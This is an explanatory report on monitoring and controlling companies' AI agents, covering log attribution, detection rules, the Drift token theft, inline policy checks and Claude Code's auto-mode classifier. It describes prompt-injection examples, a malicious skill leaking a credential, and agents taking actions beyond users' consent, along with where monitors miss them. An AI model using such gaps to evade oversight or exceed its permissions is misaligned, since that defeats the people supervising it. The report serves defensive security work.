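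All of this works only if the company has given the agent an agent identity. "Not agentic" means that Entra holds an ordinary user or application identity, which an unregistered agent may well be using. This is especially likely for assistants that an employee starts from a command line. In a design paper on such tools, Microsoft describes the existing model as a delegated token with "no identity separation today". One person may start many sessions a day, each lasting minutes or hours, so Microsoft aims to have an identity ready in under ten seconds. It considers ten to fifteen minutes acceptable for an autonomous agent that will stay in the directory. A company could therefore have excellent records of its long-running agents but be unable to distinguish its programmers' actions from those of their command-line assistants.

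### Inferring an agent from its behaviour

If the log shows only "maria.lopez", an investigator can still look for patterns that a person would be unlikely to produce. Nobody opens 400 supplier records in two minutes by hand. A program may also leave similar gaps between steps, whereas a person takes longer to read a long message than a short one. The sequence may be suspiciously regular, with every message followed by one supplier lookup and one draft. Entries at three in the morning are also odd if Maria works from nine to five.

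Each pattern also has an innocent explanation. Maria may have exported the supplier list, or she may be travelling in another time zone. Ordinary scripts with no language model also work quickly and at night. Behaviour can therefore suggest that software acted, but it rarely identifies which agent and cannot establish on whose behalf the agent acted.

Security practitioners use similar clues to tell a company's own agents from an attacker's. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Paul Reid of the security company AttackIQ advises starting with what is normal for the company's agents, including the tools and data they use. His colleague Jon Baker looks at what happened before and after an attempt to gain access. Baker also warns that an attacker working through an agent may not look very different from a company's own agent pushing against its limits.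 Speed is little help there, because software is acting in both cases.

The name a visitor gives is not proof either, because some agents present themselves as ordinary users and some other automated programs present themselves as well-known agents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports both in data from Cequence, a security company. *FP-Agent* (2026), an academic study, explains that websites rely largely on agents to identify themselves voluntarily. The study instead used typing, scrolling and mouse movements, which distinguished seven browsing agents from people under controlled conditions.

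### Akamai's test on public websites

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, tried a similar method on its customers' sites in 2026. *Identificazione dell'automazione agentica con la telemetria comportamentale* presents the work as a proof of concept that the company hopes to turn into a product feature. The researchers gave standardised prompts to Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and the Claude extension for Chrome, all of which can operate a browser for a user. They collected 2,190 labelled sequences of agent behaviour. The human sessions for comparison came from the same customers' sites.

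The method treats mouse events rather like words in a sentence. According to Akamai, the order, frequency and pauses of several events can reveal far more than a single event. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, converts each sequence into 64 numbers. A small classifier, a neural network with two hidden layers, then uses those numbers to predict whether the sequence came from an agent.

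The data contained about 85 human sessions for every agent session. A classifier trained on such data can score well by labeling every session human, so the researchers gave more weight to mistakes on agent sessions. They also made altered copies of the agent sequences, for example by adding noise or stretching the time between events.

The classifier performed far better than the three alternatives that Akamai tested. Some of these were one-class methods, which learn what one kind of session looks like and flag whatever doesn't fit. Akamai notes that one would normally expect such methods to cope better with unfamiliar data. The labelled examples of agents evidently helped, but they came from only three products, so the result is weaker evidence about other products. OpenAI announced the end of Atlas after the research finished, which shows how quickly a set of examples can become outdated.

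Agents' sessions were sparse and direct. The pointer appeared at one place, moved to another and clicked. Agents did not always work fast. They often left gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events, which Akamai attributes to the agent's "thinking".

The false positives, people whom the classifier mistook for agents, tended to be visitors who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai considers these errors reasonable because those people did behave sparsely and directly. It expects that giving the classifier the average gap between events, and the variation in those gaps, would reduce the errors.

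The study concerns public websites, and its method does not carry over directly to a company's internal logs. The accounts agent calls APIs without using a mouse, and a mailbox audit log records accounts, applications and times, but not mouse movements. The method could help identify the actions of an agent that operates an employee's browser if the company's web applications collected mouse data, but the company would then also be recording its employees' mouse movements.

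### Why a good classifier can still be wrong half the time

When agents are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of human sessions produces many false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of agent sessions (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of human sessions (its false-positive rate). These rates are illustrative, not Akamai's results. With 85 human sessions for every agent session, 8,600 sessions would include 100 by agents and 8,500 by people.

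The classifier flags 95 of the 100 agent sessions. It also flags 85 of the 8,500 human sessions, or 1%. Of the 180 flagged sessions, 95 are by agents, so the precision is about 53%. If the company blocked every flagged session, nearly half of the blocked sessions would be people's.

Akamai's researchers produced the agent sessions themselves, so the 85 to 1 ratio describes their data and doesn't show how common agents are on the web. The next table keeps recall at 95% and changes the other assumptions.

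| Human sessions per agent session | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 85 | 1% | 53% |
| 85 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

Even if the classifier caught every agent, the precision in the second row would rise only to 54%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value raises precision much more, but a stricter threshold usually means missing more agents. Maynard's *Stille Agenten nutzen bereits Ihre Website* describes the same dilemma for Akamai's customers. Looser detection may let harmful automation in, while tighter detection may block an agent that a customer authorised.

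The last row suggests that a company can make better use of behavioural evidence by examining only the accounts known to have an agent connected. The security team can get a list of these accounts from consent records. In Maria's account, for example, perhaps half of the sessions are the agent's. However, Maria and the agent may be active in the same signed-in session, which Maynard notes makes their activity harder to separate.

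### What the 68% figure measures

Baron reports that 32% of organisations in the Aembit survey could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's, and that 68% could not do so very clearly. The survey is widely quoted as finding that 68% cannot clearly distinguish the two, which overstates the result. The 68% would include an organisation that could usually tell them apart with some effort.

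The survey report's executive summary and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), an article that promotes the report, both omit the word "very". The omission makes a lack of excellent attribution look like a general inability to attribute actions.

In the same survey, though, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its underlying context or initiator (44% somewhat and 25% strongly). If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of respondents (68 + 69 − 100) said they could trace an agent's actions but could not very clearly distinguish them from a person's.

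These respondents need not have contradicted themselves, because the questions describe different tasks. Distinguishing means deciding whether an agent or a person was responsible for an entry, while tracing starts from an action already known to be an agent's. For example, nobody can tell from the "svc-finance" entry in the change history whether a person created draft 5512. But if the harness keeps a record, an investigator who suspects the accounts agent can match the draft to a tool call and find the invoice behind it. Finding the invoice would be enough to answer "yes" to the question about tracing, which asked about the context *or* the initiator.

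The wording of the answers also explains part of the difference. The 68% counts everyone except those who chose the strongest answer, while the 69% counts everyone who agreed at least somewhat. For distinguishing, 32% chose the strongest answer, compared with 25% for tracing, so respondents were no more confident about tracing.

All of these figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations. Colleagues at one company might have answered differently, since 63% of respondents also agreed that different teams describe AI agents inconsistently. A company can get better evidence by testing itself. Someone picks fifty entries from last week's logs, half that the harness's records show an agent made and half that employees confirm they made themselves. A colleague who hasn't been told which are which then labels each entry "agent" or "person", and the number of mistakes shows how well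 the company can tell them apart.

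## Monitoring from logs that already exist

Once a company can tell which log entries belong to an agent, it can search them for signs of trouble. Most of these logs already exist, because mail services, databases and identity systems write them for audits and troubleshooting. The company still has to combine the records quickly enough and know what to search for.

### From an event to an alert

Suppose that at 09:14 the accounts agent starts opening messages unrelated to invoices. Six steps come between the agent opening the first of these messages and a person responding.

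1. The platform writes the event. In this case Exchange creates a mailbox audit record.
2. A collector exports the record to the SIEM, usually by asking the platform every few minutes for anything new.
3. The SIEM normalises the fields. One log may call the account "UserId" and another "user_name", and the times may be in different zones, so the SIEM converts them to common names and one clock.
4. The SIEM joins the record to others that share an identity or a time.
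5. A detection rule compares the result with a fixed condition, or with the agent's usual behaviour (its baseline), and raises an alert.
6. Someone reads the alert, decides whether it is real and responds, for example by revoking the agent's OAuth grant.

Every step can add delay, and the slowest technical step is often the first, in which the platform makes a record available. michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data* quotes Microsoft as saying that audit records for Exchange and other core services typically appear after 60 to 90 minutes, with no guarantee. Sign-in records arrive much sooner, with 95% available within two minutes and 99% within five, according to Microsoft figures cited by InfraSOS, which sells monitoring for Microsoft 365. The agent's sign-in may therefore appear in the SIEM an hour before its actions in the mailbox do.

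Collectors have to allow for late records. A collector that requests each ten-minute period only once will never receive a record that appears an hour late. According to Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability*, the company's collector requests sign-in and directory records repeatedly, looking back between one minute and several hours. A detection rule that runs every hour and counts only events timestamped in the past hour will also miss most mailbox records, without producing an error.

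If the record of the 09:14 event takes 90 minutes to become available, it appears at 10:44. A collector that runs every ten minutes collects it by 10:54, and an hourly rule raises the alert at 11:00, so nobody can read the alert until 106 minutes after the event.

The human step can take much longer. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 heads of security by the security company Trellix. Respondents said it took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. Employees and other trusted users caused 72% of those incidents on average, so the times are not specific to agents. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* covers agents directly, reporting on a survey by the security company Cequence and the research firm EMA. It found that 32% of organisations could detect and contain an agent's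 out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 55% needed hours and manual steps. For that 55%, faster log delivery would save only a small part of the total time.

### One invoice in four logs

To follow one invoice from log to log, an investigator needs values that the records share.

| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out | What joins it to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | An application obtained a token | What the agent did with the token | Sign-in identifier, application identifier |
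| Mailbox | An application accessed a message | Why the agent opened it | Application identifier, time |
| Database | An account ran a query for a supplier | Which agent asked, and for which invoice | The account and the time |
| Model provider | The prompt, the reply and the proposed tool calls | Whether the harness executed the calls, and what changed | The provider's request identifier, if the harness records it |

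The model provider's log is the only one of the four that contains the text of the invoice and the model's reply. Vega's *Every Engineer Has an AI Agent. Nobody Can See What It's Doing* (2026) explains that large providers offer such records through an interface for compliance and auditing. Vega, which sells software for searching many logs at once, stresses that these records lack the effects of an agent's actions. The effect of a command run on a laptop appears in the laptop's records, and a change to a cloud service appears in the cloud provider's.

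The database log is the hardest to join to the others, since the time may be the only link. Suppose the MCP server sends the database 1,200 queries an hour for all its agents, or one every three seconds. The two systems' clocks may differ slightly and the model takes a few seconds to reply, so the investigator searches a ten-second window. On average, that window contains about three queries from other agents. The supplier's name may identify the right query if the database logs the text of queries, but many databases log only part of it by default.

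The guesswork disappears if the harness attaches the same random identifier to every request it makes about the same invoice, including requests that go through the MCP server. The linked records are called a trace. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, recommends traces that connect whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action and the account that the receiving system authenticated. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney work at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. A developer has to build the identifier into the harness and the MCP server, so joining records well usually requires more than the logs that already exist.

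### Two detection rules

Companies can write many useful rules that don't require a trace. The first example below raises an alert when an agent takes a type of action it has never taken before.

```
for each new record:
    operation = (record.identity, record.action, record.resource_type)

    if record.identity is less than 30 days old:
        add operation to history
    else if operation is not in history:
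        alert "first use", operation
        when a person approves it, add operation to history
```

The accounts agent's mailbox grant might include permission to send mail, which the agent has never needed. If it sends a message in its third month, the rule raises an alert because the operation "accounts-agent, send, mail" is not in the history. The rule tracks actions because a log entry can list a permission that the agent did not use.

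During the first 30 days the rule only collects history, so any misuse in that month becomes part of its baseline of normal behavior. A security team can shorten this period by filling the history from the tools listed in the agent's inventory entry.

The second rule compares how much an agent reads with how much it usually reads.

```
every hour, for each identity:
    current = number of items read in the past 24 hours
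    past    = daily totals for the 30 days before that
    usual   = 95th percentile of past

    if current > 3 * usual and current > 100:
        alert "high volume", identity, current, usual
```

Suppose the accounts agent reads 40 messages on most days of the month and 90 on each of the last two. The 95th percentile of the 30 daily totals is the second-highest value, 90, so the rule raises an alert above 270. Using the second-highest value prevents a single unusual day from raising the limit for a month. The "more than 100" condition prevents an alert when an agent that normally reads two items a day reads seven.

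Fixed thresholds are simpler and work from the first day. Kale (2026), in *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale*, suggests an alert when one identity sends more than 100 requests a minute for over 30 seconds, or reaches more than three services within a minute. The second rule can miss an agent that uses several identities unless their logs are joined. The accounts agent, for example, uses a different identity for the mailbox, the database and the accounting system. If it reached ten services in a minute, each under its own account, the rule would count one service per account and raise no alert.

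### Baselines, and agents whose work changes

Kale recommends moving from fixed thresholds to a baseline for each agent, because a fixed threshold can be wrong for some agents. In his example, an agent that moves data between systems legitimately sends requests larger than a megabyte, so it sets off a size alert every day and the security team learns to ignore the alert.

His baseline covers 30 days and includes the services an agent contacts, when it is active, how often it sends requests and how it retries after a failure. For the size of requests it stores the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, since an average would hide the difference between an agent with steady traffic and one that sends a single huge file each night. Kale also gives a sample rule that raises an alert when an agent contacts a service outside the baseline, but only if the baseline is less than seven days old. This avoids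 alerts from outdated data, but if the update job breaks, the rule stops working after a week. A company that copies the rule needs another alert for failed updates.

Willbanks (2026), in *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect*, argues that comparing an agent with its own past behaviour matters more than checking single events. An agent signs in with valid credentials and uses company-approved tools, so each action looks legitimate on its own. The signs of trouble are first-time actions, slow changes in behaviour and sequences across several systems, which a rule can miss if it connects only events close together in time. Willbanks works for Exabeam, which sells this kind of analysis, and offers no measurements. The reasoning is sound for slow sequences, but the first-use rule above shows that a single event can be enough.

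Every baseline relies on the assumption that next month will resemble last month. This assumption suits the accounts agent, which has one trigger and three tools, but not a general assistant. The assistant may summarise contracts on Monday and compare sales figures on Tuesday, and nearly every new request leads to an operation it has not performed before. If a company has 200 such assistants and each produces two first uses a day, the first rule raises 400 alerts a day. Raising the threshold until the alerts stop would also hide most misuse.

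An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly because someone updated the model, rewrote the instructions or added a tool. The inventory records these changes, so the team can use it to explain the shift and see when to rebuild the baseline. Where the harness labels each run with the type of task, the company can keep one baseline for contracts and another for sales figures. It can also compare an agent with others made from the same template. None of these methods helps much with a job that nobody has given an agent before.

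Levine and colleagues treat departures from a baseline as leads to investigate, not as evidence of an attack. A jump in an agent's costs, for instance, would not set off a security alert on its own. One of their rules matches sessions in which software flagged a prompt as an attempt to extract data and a tool returned sensitive output. They count only credentials and some kinds of personal data as sensitive, because e-mail addresses appear in agents' routine work. Even when both events occur, responders need another record to show that the data left the company.

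### What the logs showed after the Drift theft

Monitoring from logs has practical advantages even with simple detection rules. It needs no sensor and doesn't delay the agent, and a failure in the SIEM doesn't stop the agent's work. A platform's log can cover every application that connects to the platform, including agents that nobody registered. The records also remain available as evidence, and a large theft in August 2025 tested this.

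Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. An attacker stole the OAuth tokens for these connections from Salesloft and used them to copy data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

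One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which published a timeline it had rebuilt from logs. The first two columns of the table below come from Cloudflare (2025). The last column shows the result of applying the two rules from the pseudocode on the previous pages to that timeline, assuming that the chat agent had never behaved this way before.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the attacker did with the token | Rule that could have raised an alert |
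|---|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the types of data in Salesforce | First use |
| 13th, 19:33 | Examined how support cases are structured and queried them | First use |
| 14th, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and looked up limits on requests | First use |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases | First use, if counting cases was new |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases and deleted the export job | High volume |

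About four and a half days passed between the first login and the export. Even with a 90-minute delivery delay and a slow response, an alert on the 12th would have left time to revoke the token. The export itself took just over three minutes, so an hourly volume rule would have detected the theft too late to prevent it.

The attacker hid the main evidence by deleting the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant, reports that the attacker deleted query jobs elsewhere too, but that this did not affect the logs. It advises companies to review the activity of the user account behind the Drift connection, the application's sign-ins and the events that record each query. It also advises asking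 Salesforce for the attacker's exact queries, which suggests that some customers could not get them from their own records.

Salesforce's logs could not show the whole theft, because the attacker stole the tokens from Salesloft's systems and also used some of them outside Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues' report of 26 August concerned Salesforce data. Two days later they added that, on 9 August, the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Cloudflare advises companies to collect logs of connections between outside suppliers but concedes that this can be difficult.

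Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export, and started its own full investigation two days later. A company in that position that kept logs for only seven days would have lost the record of the first login before it learned of the theft. Microsoft says its identity system stores activity logs for between 7 and 30 days, depending on the licence, unless the customer sends them elsewhere.

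The Drift case concerns an agent's credentials more than its behaviour. The attacker used the tokens directly, and neither investigation describes anyone tricking the chat agent's model. The logs worked well because investigators needed to know which account had read which data. They would have needed other records to explain why a model took an action.

### A final action without its cause

While monitoring their company's own agents, Levine and colleagues at Datadog found that an application's log might contain the agent's final API call without the prompt, the retrieved document or the tool result that led to it.

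Similarly, suppose the accounts agent drafts a payment to the wrong bank account. The model may have misread the invoice, the database may have returned an outdated account number, or a fraudster may have hidden an instruction in the invoice's text. Each cause needs a different fix, but all three produce the same entry in the change history.

Kale writes that companies already have the data they need in their SIEM, Kubernetes and cloud logs, but have not searched it for agents' behaviour. (Kubernetes runs programs across many servers.) This is largely right for his purposes, since scans for unusual traffic or misused credentials don't require the model's reasoning. Levine and colleagues, however, wanted to explain actions, so they had to collect prompts, tool calls and results as one sequence.

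Logs of the model's inputs and outputs are not sufficient either. Datadog's security researchers examined a malicious "skill", a package of instructions and commands that a user can add to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In a controlled test, the skill sent out a credential while Claude Code was still preparing the text for the model. The model then refused to carry out the skill, so its log alone would have shown a successful refusal, even though the credential had already been sent.

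The security company Sysdig says that for every action an agent writes in its log, the core of the operating system records about seven processes. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports this figure, which Sysdig calls an "early insight" from the product it was launching. The announcement gives no sample size or method.

A single command to build a program may start a compiler, a linker and several small helpers, all of them necessary and harmless. The ratio is therefore better evidence that agents' logs are coarse than that they are false, and it does not mean there were six hidden actions for every reported one. It applies only to agents that run commands on a machine. When the accounts agent calls Microsoft's mail service, the company cannot observe any processes on Microsoft's servers.

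Sysdig's technical head, Loris Degioanni, goes further and says that an agent's account of its actions is "not evidence". This is reasonable for a summary the model wrote. A tool call recorded by the harness is stronger evidence because separate code writes the record when the call happens, although an attacker who controls the machine could alter both the summary and the record. Comparing the agent's log with the operating system's can reveal such a change, but this requires a sensor on the machine.

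### Uneven coverage and the cost of keeping records

Logs also vary with the supplier and the customer's settings. Microsoft starts collecting Graph activity logs only when an administrator enables them, so a company that first turns them on during an investigation will have none from before then. To monitor agents inside purchased software, a company depends on the records the supplier chooses to provide, which may be only a count of answered tickets.

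A central log can also miss agents at the company's own sites. Many companies send requests to models through a gateway, a shared entry point that records each request. Levine and colleagues found agents and other applications at Datadog that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly, so the gateway had no record of them.

Storage becomes expensive when a company keeps the text that agents read and write. If 200 agents each complete 500 tasks a day, with ten model calls per task, they make a million calls a day. Storing only the time, the identity and the tool for each call, at about 2 kilobytes, takes 2 gigabytes a day. Storing the full text, at about 40 kilobytes a call, takes 40 gigabytes a day, or 7.2 terabytes over 180 days. A SIEM that charges by volume would cost twenty times as much for the full text.

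Among Datadog's customers, the average request more than doubled in length over a year for the median customer and quadrupled for those at the 90th percentile. System prompts, the standing instructions that an application sends with each request, made up 69% of the input. Because these prompts repeat, a company could store each version once and log only a reference to it afterwards. In the example above, removing 69% of the text would reduce 40 gigabytes to about 12.

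Storing the full text creates a second problem, because the accounts agent's prompts contain suppliers' bank details and a personnel agent's contain far more sensitive data. The log becomes a copy of the company's sensitive data with its own list of people who can read it. In the Trellix survey, privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, at 46%. One compromise is to keep the basic record for a long time and the full text for only a few weeks, with stricter limits on who can read the full text.

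### How many companies say they can trace their agents

Survey results vary widely depending on how much tracing the questions cover. The figures below all come from companies that sell security products. The Illumio survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and Help Net Security reported both of its results. SailPoint, an identity management vendor, published its figure in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025).

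| Survey | What respondents said their organisation had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| SailPoint | The ability to track and audit all data that agents use or share | 52% |
| Illumio | The ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Salt Security | The ability to trace every agent's full path consistently | 12.5% |

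If everyone answered both of Illumio's questions, at least 35% of respondents claimed visibility but could not audit every action. The two answers are compatible because a company with sign-in records and mailbox logs has some view of how agents reach its data but may have no record of what happened between the mailbox and the payment.

Salt's 12.5% is low partly because it counts only organisations that can trace the full path of all their agents. According to ITmedia, that path runs from the first instruction through the agent's decisions, tools and API calls to the final result. A company that can trace 49 of its 50 agents falls into the other 87.5%, along with companies that can trace none, so 87.5% is not the share of organisations that cannot see what their agents do.

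According to ITPro, more than 60% of respondents to Salt's survey believed they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent did the day before. These are estimates rather than timed results, but tracing one agent's actions over one day is close to what an investigator faces after a wrong payment.

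## Inspecting and blocking actions at runtime

A log rule raises its alert after the accounts agent has drafted the payment, whereas an inline check can stop the draft.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

The procedure has five steps, whichever product performs it.

1. A component in the call's path intercepts the call.
2. The component gathers the agent's identity, the tool's name and arguments, and any context it can get, such as the user's request and the results of earlier calls.
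3. It evaluates all this against the company's policy.
4. It returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny, or hold until a person approves.
5. It records the verdict, the rule behind it and the details of the call.

In step 2, the check has to take the agent's identity from the credential that secures the connection. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if the check instead trusts a name written in the request, the agent effectively chooses its own identity.

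A policy for the accounts agent can be short. The check applies the first rule that matches.

```
1. allow  read_mail, look_up_supplier
2. deny   create_draft  if the supplier is not in the supplier database
3. deny   create_draft  if the bank account differs from the one on file
4. hold   create_draft  if the amount is over 10,000 euros
5. allow  create_draft
6. deny   everything else
```

Three proposed drafts for a known supplier would get three different verdicts.

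| Draft the model proposes | First matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 euros to the account on file | 5 | Allow |
| 18,000 euros to the account on file | 4 | Hold |
| 2,400 euros to a different account | 3 | Deny |

The invoice behind the last draft might contain a fraudster's hidden instruction to use another account. Rule 3 stops the draft even if nobody recognises the instruction, because it only compares two account numbers. But if the supplier really has changed banks, the verdict is a false denial, meaning the check has blocked a legitimate action, and someone in finance has to confirm the new account and update the record.

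Rule 3 works only if the check itself looks up the account number on file. If the agent supplied that number, the check would be comparing one model output with another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that when the surrounding software cannot supply reliable facts about a call, a policy either denies too much or relies on "attributes produced by the very model it governs".

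### When a person has to decide

A hold helps only if the person who receives it examines the action. A prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" gives that person very little information to judge it by. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its destination, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The person should be able to approve the action once, edit the arguments, narrow the agent's scope or deny the request. For the 18,000-euro draft, the prompt could show the invoice next to the supplier's record.

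Frequent permission requests make people careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

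Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so an accountant who approves real payments might well catch more than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss. Outside the experiment, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people look more closely when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. A reviewer would probably pay more attention to each held draft if there were three a week rather than fifty a day.

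### Where the check can sit

The information available to a check depends on where it runs.

| Place | What the check receives | What it cannot see | What the company must install |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent platform's own hook | The proposed tool and its inputs, often with the conversation | What the tool does once it runs, and agents on other platforms | Nothing beside the agent, but it needs a checking service |
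| A gateway in front of models or MCP tools | Prompts and replies, or tool calls and their tokens | Traffic that takes another route | The gateway, and new connection settings for each agent |
| The harness | The whole sequence of instructions, calls and results | What happens inside a tool | Code or a setting in every harness |
| The operating system | Files opened, programs started, network connections | The business purpose, and effects inside cloud services | Software on each machine |

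According to Microsoft (2026), Copilot Studio calls Defender before an agent uses a tool, a topic (a scripted part of a conversation) or a knowledge source. In Microsoft's sample request, a user has asked the agent to e-mail a customer, but the proposed call also includes a stranger's address in the blind-copy field. The sample reply blocks the call and gives the blind-copy address as the reason.

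The reply has only a yes-or-no field for blocking, so this hook cannot return "hold". The company would have to change rule 4 of the accounts policy to a denial or leave large drafts to the person who approves payments in the accounting system. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes two more limits for companies that connect the security vendor's checking service. The hook runs before a tool does, so it never checks the tool's output. It also cannot change a call, so a rule that should mask sensitive data only reports the match and lets the call through.

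A gateway in front of models receives the prompt and the reply, including any proposed tool call. A gateway in front of MCP tools receives the call, but usually not the conversation that led to it. Neither can check an agent that connects directly to the model or the tool. For MCP servers, a company can prevent direct connections by giving the credentials only to the gateway.

The harness has the most context, but Oswal and Cadeddu note that a check there fails together with the agent it is supposed to limit, and that the same team modifies both the check and the agent under the same deadlines.

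At the operating system, a check can examine what a tool does instead of how the agent describes it. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, test a tool that claims to validate a software patch. It does so, but also silently deletes a system file with password data. The tool call looks normal, so the three kinds of defence that they compared it with all handled the case badly:

- A set of fixed rules had no rule for the tool and let it run, while refusing seven harmless calls.
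- A model that reviewed each tool call refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never got as far as the malicious tool.
- A monitor that reacts to events identified the deletion and stopped the program, but the file was already gone.

AgentBouncer intercepts system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to do things like delete a file or open a connection. In one case, it denied only a file deletion, and the agent finished its task.

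The same method would be less useful for the accounts agent. Its payment draft leaves the machine as an encrypted request to the accounting system, so the operating system can detect the connection but can't read the bank account in the draft. AgentBouncer adds a proxy, a program that relays network requests, to inspect such traffic. The proxy would still need the supplier's record to detect a wrong account.

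Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found that checks close to the model generally have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks close to the data or service. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes an e-mail to that address.

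A check on the e-mail tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but not that the request came from an invitation. A gateway at the e-mail service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it has to block all outside mail or let this message through. A check in the program that runs the whole workflow can trace the request to the invitation and deny it for that reason. But if another component calls the e-mail service directly, only the service's own check applies.

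The accounts agent already has a check of this last kind, because its service account can create drafts but not approve payments. Cloud platforms also have such checks. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call passes through Amazon's permission system. According to Surapani and colleagues, that system checks whether the agent may call a function, but not whether the call serves the user's task. They therefore recommend several layers of checks, though someone then has to keep several policies consistent.

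### The five runtime controls

Oswal and Cadeddu include the inline check as one of five controls. They derive each control from a question a company has to answer about an agent's action.

| Control | Question | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does the company know that this agent exists? | An agent that never asks for permission stays invisible |
| Identity | Which agent is this, provably? | The policy cannot tell whose action it is judging |
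| Governance | May the agent take this action? | The company learns of the action but cannot stop it |
| Attestation | What happened, in a form that an outsider can verify? | The company has only the vendor's word for each verdict |
| Supply chain | What is the agent made of, and has that changed? | An agent with a tampered component passes the other four |

Governance is the inline check. In one system, it denies any action that no policy permits, including actions nobody has defined yet. The system lists these undefined actions for an administrator, who can then write a rule. It keeps one row for each type of action, because an agent may retry a refused action in a loop, and a row for every attempt could fill the table. Each row holds parameter names without their values, since nobody has decided which values are safe to keep.

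The policy service also checks a kill switch on every request, so an administrator who switches off the accounts agent stops its next action without waiting for its credential to expire. For attestation, the service signs each verdict and links it mathematically to the previous one. Customers can verify an exported copy of the verdicts without using Aurite's systems.

Oswal and Cadeddu count four of the five controls as built, but they list discovery as partial in their status table because nothing yet runs the code that searches for unknown agents. The supply-chain control is a separate tool and does not affect verdicts.

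They report no measured delays or false-denial rates, but they explain that each action is delayed by a trip across the network, a policy evaluation and a write to storage. Signing each record before replying would make requests queue behind one another. The service can instead reply first and sign shortly afterwards, but the latest records then lack protection against tampering until they are signed.

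They also admit that one verifier in their system checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A company can look for such failures by regularly submitting a harmless test action that the policy must deny.

### Fixed rules and a second model

The accounts policy consists of fixed rules, so the same call and the same records always produce the same verdict. The rules cannot assess whether a payment makes sense, for instance whether an office of ten people would order 9,000 euros' worth of printer paper. A second model can assess this, but it may be wrong in ways that nobody can predict from reading a policy, and each assessment takes time and costs money.

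Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check in the harness that combines fixed rules with a second model. The fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the user's project, which people can review and undo. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the second model unless one of the user's own narrow rules already permits them. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "block", it evaluates the call again with step-by-step reasoning.

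| Anthropic's test data | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's wishes that got through, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data that got through, of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false denials but lets more than twice as many harmful actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, but that request did not clearly cover overwriting the project's history.

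BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test that produced far worse results. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). Miss rates depend strongly on the choice of cases, and the testers deliberately built situations where permitted and forbidden targets were close together, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

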